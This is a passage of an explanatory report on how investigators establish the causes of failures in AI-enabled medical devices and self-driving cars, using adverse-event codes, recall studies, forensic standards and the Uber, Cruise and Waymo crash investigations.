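A final report may still carry D15, "Cause Not Established". IMDRF's examples apply this code both when investigators had almost nothing to examine and when they cleared the device. In one example, air passed the sensor in a dialysis line without setting off the alarm, and the manufacturer received neither the device nor its logs. In another, a patient died after a defibrillator gave no shock, and the manufacturer confirmed from the recorded heart signals that the device had correctly classified each one as unsuitable for a shock. Readers need the other codes to tell these cases apart, such as B17 for the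 unreturned dialysis equipment and C1902 for the defibrillator. A related code, D1501, is for a cause that the manufacturer links to the device but cannot trace further.

The code for a failure of training is D19, "Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process". The FDA numbers the term 4320. The FDA's definition, reproduced in CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*, an entry in a French catalogue of medical terms, covers any problem with the process or the datasets that developers used for training or validation. Too few elderly patients, wrong labels and a badly chosen test set would all get the same code, although each needs a different remedy. IMDRF keeps the D codes broad on purpose and leaves the details to the narrative.

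### A missed pneumonia, code by code

The last example in IMDRF's guide is a missed diagnosis by AI. A hospital uses software that reads chest X-rays and flags suspected pneumonia for priority review. The software does not flag the pneumonia of a 73-year-old with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The diagnosis comes late, and the patient deteriorates and goes into intensive care. IMDRF codes the case as follows.

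| What happened | Code |
|---|---|
| The software did not flag the pneumonia | A090803, False Negative Result |
| The component involved was software | G02008, Computer Software |
| The patient's pneumonia got worse | E0733, Pneumonia |
| Diagnosis and treatment came late, and the illness progressed | F13, F04, F05, F30 and F07 |
| The manufacturer examined device data | B24, Event History Log Review |
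| The hospital supplied information | B15, Analysis of Information Provided by User/Third Party |
| The software took certain opacities common in COPD for normal variation | C1010, Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified |
| The training data had too few elderly patients with other illnesses | D19, Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process |

The shortage of elderly patients is a plausible cause, but nobody in the example tests it by retraining the network with more of them. The update may also be to blame, since the problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. If the previous version had the same shortage in its training data and still caught cases like this one, the shortage alone cannot explain the miss. The update might have changed a threshold, or extra training on other conditions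 might have made the network worse at detecting this one.

Running the patient's X-ray through both versions would be a sensible first step. The manufacturer could presumably record that as testing of the device, B01, but the example does not include that code. IMDRF's coding still follows its own rules, because a D code records the manufacturer's conclusion and requires no particular kind of proof.

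Outsiders cannot use the FDA's downloadable files to count how often manufacturers blame training (code D19), because the files include codes for the device problem and the effect on the patient but not the B, C and D codes. The FDA's data service, openFDA, does count device problems. In about four months from late April 2026, reporters used "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" 72,988 times and "Computer Software Problem" 11,850 times. None of the most frequent terms is specific to AI, as expected of terms that describe what people observed rather than why it happened.

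### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues made the first systematic study of MAUDE reports on AI devices, linking 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. They report that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure seems inconsistent with their own table, in which the four largest product categories hold 776 reports, or 82%. The concentration is high by either figure. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor called Dario, account for 594 of the reports.

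Those two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Nobody knows how often people used each device, so the reports give no failure rate, and a company that reports diligently will look worse than one that does not. Some of the Dario reports describe user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A platform that relays hospital patients' heart signals and alarms had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

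The missing fields are a bigger obstacle to finding causes.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location may be missing because hospitals and importers fill in that part of the form, while nearly all reports come from manufacturers. Its absence matters for a learned system because the system's accuracy can change with the patients and the equipment. Researchers in the Swiss mammography study could connect missed cancers with one make of X-ray machine only because they knew which machine had produced each scan.

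Manufacturers sometimes cannot get the information missing from an adverse-event report. In one Dario report, the user refused to troubleshoot with the company, which then had too little information to investigate. In another, the user never answered repeated messages.

A report field can mislead even when it has been filled in. Manufacturers classified 857 of the 943 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths, but the reporter attributed neither death to the device. Both people who died used the Dario monitor. In November 2018 a woman told the company that her husband had died, and it later emerged that his death was unrelated to the device. In February 2019 a man reported the death of his wife, who had many health complications, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. IMDRF now has a code for such cases, F29, "Death Not Related to Reported Adverse Event".

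In another case, from January 2019, a hospital patient received a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, a computer assessment of the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors referred the patient for urgent cardiac catheterisation. The database lists the event as an injury, but HeartFlow investigated and traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake, finding no problem with the software.

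Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label here because the device did not cause the harm. That seems too strict, since the regulation covers user error and requires only that a device may have contributed. Accident investigators could count both an analyst's slip and a working process that let it reach the patient as contributing factors. But the case shows that little can be learned about the network from the label. Anyone who counted injuries as AI failures would include this one, and the only evidence against including it comes from the manufacturer.

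### Why one wrong prediction is not a malfunction

Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues use this example to show why the idea of a malfunction fits learned systems badly. If the device's probabilities are accurate, one in five patients with this result will be healthy, and any of them could file a complaint about a device that works as it should.

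A group of patients, unlike a single patient, can show that a device is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the disease occurs. In the same example, the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease, but only 30 have it. If the device were accurate, about 80 would be expected to have it, so the device is miscalibrated. A much smaller group could be enough to raise suspicion. If ten unrelated patients each had a true 80% chance of disease, the probability that three or fewer would have it is less than one in 1,000.

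A single case can still reveal a malfunction if there is evidence beyond the wrong answer, such as signs that the software read a corrupted image or another patient's scan. Comparing two cases can also reveal a problem. Babic and colleagues describe an imaginary skin cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so gives false alarms more often for pale patients. If two patients are alike in every medically relevant way but get very different results, something is wrong with the detector. But a clinician who sees only one of them has no reason to report anything.

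Other problems never reach the database because nobody regards them as events. Doctors who find a triage tool useless may just ignore it. Distribution shift does not count as an adverse event either, even when it gradually makes a device less accurate.

### What recalls add

A recall shows that a company found a problem serious enough to correct. Researchers have therefore asked whether adverse-event reports predict recalls and what causes companies give for the recalls.

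Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. The researchers combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries and estimated a hazard ratio for each type of problem. A hazard ratio of 3 means that, at any given time, companies recall devices with that problem at three times the rate of otherwise similar devices without it.

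| Type of problem | Recalled, with the problem | Recalled, without it | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 12 of 31 | 31 of 872 | 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71) |
| Insufficient information | 9 of 18 | 34 of 885 | 3.09 (0.90 to 12.87) |

Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference in the rate of recall. Ren and colleagues still count both as associated with recall, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. The data suggest a higher recall rate, but they are consistent with either a tenfold increase or no increase.

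Some reports may also have come after the recall, because the researchers recorded whether anyone had reported a type of problem by the end of the study. The European notices announce corrective actions, so a connection with recalls is almost automatic. A link between "usage" and recalls would not show that users caused the failures, because a reporter or researcher assigned the "usage" category.

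The researchers found no report or notice for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. These sources therefore contained no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

The stated causes of recalls are not much more specific. Chen, Teng and colleagues examined 162 recalls of AI devices in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025). The most common root cause was software design, with 68 recalls (42%). The second most common was "under investigation by firm", with 37 (23%), compared with 9% among recalls of all devices that reached the market by the same route. Device design accounted for 13 recalls and use error for two.

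None of the categories refers to training data. A failure caused by too few elderly patients in the training data might be classified under software design, as might one caused by a badly chosen threshold or an ordinary programming mistake. The categories also mostly reflect the company's own analysis, which the FDA checks for plausibility. The 42% figure shows that companies often attribute the problem to their software, but it cannot be used to estimate how often training was at fault.

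### The TruDi reports

The hardest case to interpret is TruDi, a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared reports to the FDA from before and after AI was added. The agency had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years without AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events in roughly four years with it.

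At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of the reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, arguing that the AI contributed.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and the system or its AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits.

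Integra is right that the reports do not establish a cause. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but Reuters does not give the number of operations, which may also have grown. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of the same incident, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt more. The update may also have included changes unrelated to AI. It is unclear how the AI would have caused the alleged error in locating an instrument, because the feature Acclarent described does a different task: it identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points.

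But such a large increase after a known change, with many reports of the same kind of error, is a good reason to investigate. Neither the reports nor Integra's reply establishes whether the AI was a cause. If the system kept recordings of the operations, engineers could rerun the software on them with the machine-learning features off and see whether the displayed position changed. They could also compare error rates per operation between hospitals that installed the update at different times.

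### How the reports fare against the five requirements

To state a cause adequately, investigators need to make the failure go away in a test, rule out other explanations, find similar cases, identify a workable remedy and give enough information for others to repeat the test. Adverse-event reports are most useful for finding similar cases. Many of the reports about the microbe identification system describe it giving an organism the wrong name, a pattern that no single report would have shown. The system compares each sample with a library of known profiles, and Babic and colleagues think that gaps in the library explain many of the errors.

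The reports are much less useful for ruling out other causes. Reuters found at least 16 alleging that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to classify heart rhythms, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way the data were displayed and to "user confusion", but declined to explain fully what had happened in each. The public record is not enough to determine how many of the 16 were failures of perception.

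Readers also cannot repeat a test from the public files, which have fields for a device's model and lot number but none for the threshold in force or the image that the network misread. A manufacturer may have tested its explanation thoroughly and reported this in the narrative, but the reader would still have to trust it. A separate field lists the company's remedy, with options such as "recall" and "modification/adjustment", but does not show whether the remedy worked.

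Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on products in the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming. An investigator could reasonably start with those 115, but it would be a mistake to assume that AI caused the events in all of them or played no part in the other 1,286.

### Proposed repairs

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report on performance regularly, perhaps every three months. A manufacturer would have to disclose any substantial change to its training data or to the conditions in which people use the device, and compare results for similar patients and across demographic groups. These reports would reveal a miscalibrated device, which reports of individual events cannot do. But a manufacturer can disclose only the shifts it notices, and to measure accuracy it needs the patients' eventual diagnoses,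 which are usually in the hospital's records.

The FDA would also need people to read these reports. According to Reuters, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main technical units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesperson said the agency is still recruiting AI specialists.

Another proposal is to have every serious injury or death independently investigated before the manufacturer files its report. This would address the reliance on the manufacturer's account, and the caseload looks manageable, since the 943 reports included only 86 injuries and deaths over 14 years. But thirty days is very little time for an investigation, and a longer wait would delay the warning. It would be better to keep the deadline for a first report and have independent investigators supply the conclusion later. IMDRF's codes already allow for this, because manufacturers can update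 them in follow-up reports.

The FDA has begun to look for evidence beyond individual adverse-event reports. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, announced a contract with the agency to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part and wants to measure how devices perform over time. The project is still at an early stage, and Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

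Such measurements could supply the failure rates that MAUDE lacks and show whether a device does worse at one hospital than at another. ECRI now also accepts reports about AI through its own network for reporting device problems, and has received the first ones. Schabacker wants hospitals to examine how well clinicians check the software's output, too. Requiring a clinician to look at every X-ray does not show how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes, and a hospital that has never measured this will struggle to tell whether a missed diagnosis was an unusual lapse or the normal result of a quick glance.

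## Forensic engineering standards and crash investigations

Investigators with access to a vehicle, its software and its recordings can test a suspected cause, which writers of adverse-event reports seldom do. Most forensic engineering standards for this work date from investigations of burnt wiring and cracked metal, and some of their assumptions do not hold for neural networks. A cracked axle stays cracked until someone repairs it, but a manufacturer can remotely replace the network in thousands of cars overnight.

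### Preserving evidence that an update can replace

ASTM International, a standards body, publishes two practices on handling evidence. Under E1188, an investigator documents each item before moving it, labels it, protects it from damage and records everyone who handles it. Under E860, which covers testing, an investigator should warn the client before any test or dismantling that could alter an item, and give other interested parties a chance to take part, because they can't examine the item in its original state once it has been altered.

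Destructive testing is hardly a problem with a neural network, because anyone who has the weights file can copy it exactly and run as many tests as they like on the copy. But an update can overwrite the version in the car before anyone has examined it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), the company replaced the software in 3,067 robotaxis between 5 and 17 November 2025 because they were driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA sent its detailed questions on 3 December. Waymo had to fix the fault promptly to protect children boarding those buses, but it also needed to archive the old release in a form that still ran.

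For a learned system, the notice that E860 requires before a destructive test should therefore be given before an update. Besides the weights and thresholds, the archive should include the surrounding code, the maps and preferably the same type of computer. A network can give slightly different scores on different chips, which matters if the original score was just below the threshold. In its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact version in use at each incident. For every relevant change since March 2020, Waymo also had to identify the versions before and after and state whether the old one was still in operation.

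American courts can penalise a company that loses such files. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. But a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party intended to keep its opponent from using them. A company that overwrote a network to make its cars safer will rarely have had that intent, so this harsh penalty gives it little reason to keep an archive.

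### Testing rival explanations

NFPA 921, the National Fire Protection Association's guide for fire investigators, tells them to collect data, form hypotheses and try to disprove each one. If no hypothesis survives, or more than one does, they should report the cause as undetermined. The guide also rejects "negative corpus" reasoning, in which an investigator rules out every accidental source of ignition and concludes that someone must have lit the fire, without any evidence of the flame that started it.

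Investigators of perception failures can take the same shortcut by blaming gaps in the training data once they have ruled out problems with the camera, the code and the processor's speed. The data may have lacked similar cases, but ruling out the other causes they considered does not establish this. They still need evidence that the data had too few such cases, and a test in which adding them changes the result.

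Unlike a fire investigator, who cannot repeat the original fire, an engineer can run a stored network on a stored image thousands of times. This makes it easy to disprove a hypothesis, but also to keep changing things until something works. An engineer who tries 200 small edits to an image may well find a few that restore the detection for reasons unrelated to the accident. It helps to write down the hypotheses before running the tests and to report the edits that made no difference.

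IEC 62740, an international standard from 2015, covers how to choose a root-cause method. It divides the work into setting up the analysis, establishing the facts, analysing them, validating the result and presenting it. It describes about a dozen techniques, including Why-Because Analysis and CAST, and compares their strengths without ranking them. Its definition of a root cause is close to Ladkin's.

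Some of these techniques don't work well for networks. A fault tree works down from an accident to the component failures that could have produced it, but a network can give a wrong answer without any component failing. Why-Because Analysis, which could explain the Warsaw crash without identifying a broken part, works better. Whichever method the analysts choose, they should record the software version in the description of the event, because the fleet may be several versions ahead by the time they finish, and a root cause in the old version may no longer exist.

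### What a court requires of an expert

In a US federal court, the judge decides whether jurors may hear an expert at all. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which a 2023 amendment clarified, the side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. It has to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging a method:

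- whether anyone can test it, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant specialists generally accept it

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tyre, extended the judge's duty to engineers.

Under Daubert, the relevant error rate is how often the expert's method identifies the wrong cause. When the evidence is a network, this is easy to confuse with the network's own error rate. A judge who knows that a detector misses 2% of pedestrians still does not know how often the expert wrongly blames glare.

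Engineers could measure an expert's error rate by building networks with known faults. They might train some without dusk images, set the threshold too high in others, and ask the expert to diagnose each one without being told its fault. An expert who correctly diagnoses 42 of 50 networks has an error rate of 16%. The rate would probably be higher in real accidents, because planted faults are more clear-cut and usually come one at a time.

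Updates also make it harder to meet the last condition of Rule 702. An expert who tests the current release must show that it behaves like the one in the crash, which may be impossible without the old weights.

Rule 407 also keeps out some of the most informative evidence. It bars a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. A judge may admit the improvement for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. If the repaired network brakes for the recorded pedestrian and the old one does not, that is good evidence of a cause, but the plaintiff may have to prove the cause without mentioning the repair. Many federal courts do admit tests and analyses done after an accident, which they treat as distinct from the repair itself. A test in which an expert changes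 one setting in an archived copy of the old network is therefore more likely to be admitted.

### How the NTSB reaches a probable cause

The NTSB investigates crashes outside the courts, with the help of "parties", organisations that can supply technical knowledge. It excludes their lawyers and insurers. Parties help to gather facts and may propose findings, but the board does the analysis and its members vote on the conclusions. The board can also expel a party. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California for publishing details early, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

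The board can hardly investigate a learned system without the manufacturer's help, because the manufacturer may be the only organisation able to decode the logs. But the manufacturer may also expect to be sued. RAND, a research institute, pointed out this conflict of interest in a 1999 study that the board had commissioned.

An NTSB final report lists findings and gives a short statement of probable cause, which usually also names contributing factors. Federal law does not define "probable cause", and under the board's regulations, its investigations do not determine liability or blame. The board's recommendations are not binding. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to many of them, but still regards NTSB investigations as the gold standard.

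Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) own report on an accident in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The ban keeps the board from becoming a witness for one side. Courts may still admit the investigators' factual reports, such as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on how Uber's software behaved before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. A plaintiff could therefore show jurors that report's timeline but not the board's interpretation of it.

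### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its full investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

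| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Travelling along the next lane, or standing still after each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
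| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; too late to steer round her |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins to slow gently and sounds a warning |

*Blind Spot*, a summary of the case, explains that the software reset its tracking each time it changed the pedestrian's class, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. It had recorded her earlier positions but did not use them to predict her path after the class changed. Without that history, it had no measure of her speed and assumed that she was standing still. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

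Uber's developers deliberately built in the gap between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds because they worried about false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would warn the operator and slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

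Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the approach with that braking switched on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of them and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The board treated these facts very differently in its conclusions.

| Condition | Place in the NTSB's conclusions |
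|---|---|
| The operator was looking at a phone and did not monitor the road or the system | Probable cause |
| Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised operators ineffectively and did too little about their growing overreliance on the system | Contributing, as a result of a poor safety culture |
| The pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk | Contributing |
| Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently | Contributing |
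| The software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly | Finding only |
| The software's design limited emergency braking | Finding only |
| Uber switched off Volvo's safety systems without fully replacing them | Finding only |

The probable cause does not mention the perception system's failure, yet that failure passes the but-for test about as well as the operator's inattention does. If the software had predicted the pedestrian's path three seconds earlier, the car could have braked. The board also found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

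The choice makes more sense given the purpose of the trip. Uber was testing an unfinished system on a public road, and everyone involved expected it to make mistakes, which the operator was there to catch. On that view, the misclassification was one of the expected mistakes, and the failure was in the protection against it. The board did hold Uber responsible for the software's limits, but under "risk assessment". Treating the misclassification as expected is a judgement about what was normal, as in the extension of Halpern's theory. It would be harder to defend for a commercial robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

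Others identified a different cause from the same evidence. Smart Cities Dive reported that the car failed to stop because Uber had not programmed it to react to jaywalkers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Uber tested its revised software against the crash and, according to Fortune (2019), told the NTSB that the software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is useful evidence that the fault lay in the software, but it does not show which fix was needed, because the revision made several changes, including keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changed and removing a one-second delay before braking. The earlier braking does suggest that the delay mattered less than the lost position history,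 because the delay began only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Keeping the path history might have been enough even if the network had kept switching between "vehicle" and "bicycle". The rule that discarded the history was ordinary code. Investigators who set out only to explain why the network misclassified her could have spent months on the training data and missed that rule.

### San Francisco, 2023

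On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, did the technical analysis and traced the dragging to a misjudged impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors used by the collision software detected little more than the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the neighbouring lane. The software placed her beside the car rather than in front of it and classified the crash as a side impact. The car then drove off because Cruise had designed it to pull out of traffic after a side impact.

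A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The system briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The first impact and the dragging need separate statements of cause. The Nissan is a but-for cause of both, but blaming it for the dragging would hide the part that Cruise could correct. The software's misjudgment of the impact explains the dragging but not the first collision. The dragging itself has more than one candidate cause. Better perception would have located the woman in front of the car. A rule to stay stopped after any contact with a person would have protected her only if the software recognized that the car had hit a person, while a rule to stay stopped after every collision would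 have protected her even without that recognition.

Exponent's engineers could reconstruct the movements of the car and the pedestrian from video and sensor recordings and compare them with the software's logs. This is much better evidence than an outsider normally gets. But the engineers worked for the company under investigation and depended on it for the data, and readers of the published analysis cannot rerun the software. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash. Cruise never really tested that claim on the road, because General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service.

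Much of Quinn Emanuel's report deals with what Cruise told people. The lawyers reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. They found that staff had played the video to regulators without pointing out the dragging, and that connection problems may have kept some regulators from seeing it. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other failings. Cruise had held nearly all the evidence about the cause for several days, and its first public account left out the dragging, the event that most needed explaining. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

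### Waymo's cars and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it while students were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October based on one media report. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

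Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles by 24 November, when Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask about a fix.

If Waymo's recall report is right, the fault was in prediction and planning, although the videos might suggest that the cars failed to recognise the buses or their signals. The software includes features that keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as buses. According to the report, a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to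 clear the path.

The report's statement of cause is fairly good. It identifies a specific change, explains how the change produced the behaviour, and accounts for the timing, since the first known event came on 22 September. But it mentions only "successful validation" of the fix, and does not describe a test in which Waymo restored the old prediction method and the cars remained stopped. It also leaves the field headed "Description of the cause" blank and puts the explanation under the description of the defect. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, while the district counted 19 incidents. The difference could come from different ways of counting or from passes with another cause.

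Waymo's explanation also answers Koopman's question about whether the problem was old or new. Koopman argued that if the problem was new, the company's record over millions of earlier miles was weak evidence about safety near school buses, because different software had driven those miles.

The passes continued after the update. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and its transport director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24.

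The best-documented case of a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus occurred on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. In clear daylight, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a question to a remote helper in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed before the helper answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and one more car followed.

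The NTSB had not determined that human error led to the illegal pass, despite the headline of an early article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The remote assistant's wrong answer is very probably a but-for cause, since the car was stationary until it received that answer. Other possible causes are that the software needed help to interpret a stopped school bus in daylight and that Waymo had designed it to proceed on one person's word. The assistant may also have had a poor view of the signals. In its December letter, NHTSA had already asked for video of any remote assistance and for Waymo's criteria for letting a car proceed.

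The board has made Waymo and the school district parties to its investigation. The investigation also covers an incident on 14 January in which a Waymo car passed a school bus and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, another on 25 March. The board is separately investigating a Waymo car's collision with a child in Santa Monica. It had not announced a probable cause for the school-bus cases by mid-November 2026. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

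### What it means when a failure returns

A statement of cause implies a prediction about what the repair will do. If the changed prediction method was the only reason Waymo's cars passed school buses, the passes should have stopped once every car had the new software. NHTSA opened a review of the recall on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that the agency will investigate what caused the later ones.

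Before concluding that Waymo got the cause wrong, an investigator has to establish which software each car was running. The Austin district complained of five violations after 5 November, the date of a letter in which Waymo said that updates were in place. But the rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old version. *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, in The Truth About Cars, reports that the district also announced a 20th citation as of 1 December. A citation can arrive some time after the offence, so that offence may also have happened before the rollout finished. The January passes happened after the rollout, so this doubt does not apply to them.

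The investigator also has to check whether a repeated failure had the same cause as the earlier ones. On 12 January the car waited instead of driving off to get out of the bus's way, and a person gave it the wrong answer. This does not refute Waymo's explanation of the autumn passes, but it shows that the same violation could happen in a second way, so removing the first could not be a complete remedy. A later pass in which the software again calculated that it was blocking the bus would do far more to undermine Waymo's explanation.

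The rate also matters because the periods before and after the fix differ in length. The faulty release was in general use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted almost a year when NHTSA opened its review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars passed 12 buses in 6,000 encounters before the fix and 15 in 22,500 after it. The count would have risen, but the rate would have fallen from 2 to about 0.67 per 1,000 encounters.

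| | Encounters | Illegal passes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 6,000 | 12 | 1 in 500 |
| After the fix | 22,500 | 15 | 1 in 1,500 |

Most of the passes happened after the fix, yet the rate fell by two-thirds. If nothing else changed, the repaired fault caused about eight of the original 12 and something else caused the other four.

The real figures might be similar or much worse. Waymo told a television station that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, which Koopman quotes sceptically in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the company later said it had received no citations since March. Citations are a poor measure, though, because they depend on who is watching. Austin's came from cameras on its buses, whereas Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on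 bystanders. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a rate. But the agency has marked the manufacturer's incident count and the total as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

Even if the passes had stopped completely, that would have only partly supported Waymo's explanation, because the November release also contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, and any of them might have been the cause.

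A period without failures is weak evidence that a rare failure has been fixed. After n encounters without a failure, an investigator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If cars used to pass one in every 500 buses they encountered, 1,500 encounters without a pass are good evidence that the rate has fallen. For a fault that appears once in 50 million miles, the same evidence would require 150 million miles without a recurrence, all on software similar enough to count as the same system. Waymo may drive that far within a couple of years but will have changed the software many times by then. Investigators of crashes like those in Tempe and San Francisco therefore cannot wait to see whether the failure recurs and need to test the cause on the recorded event.

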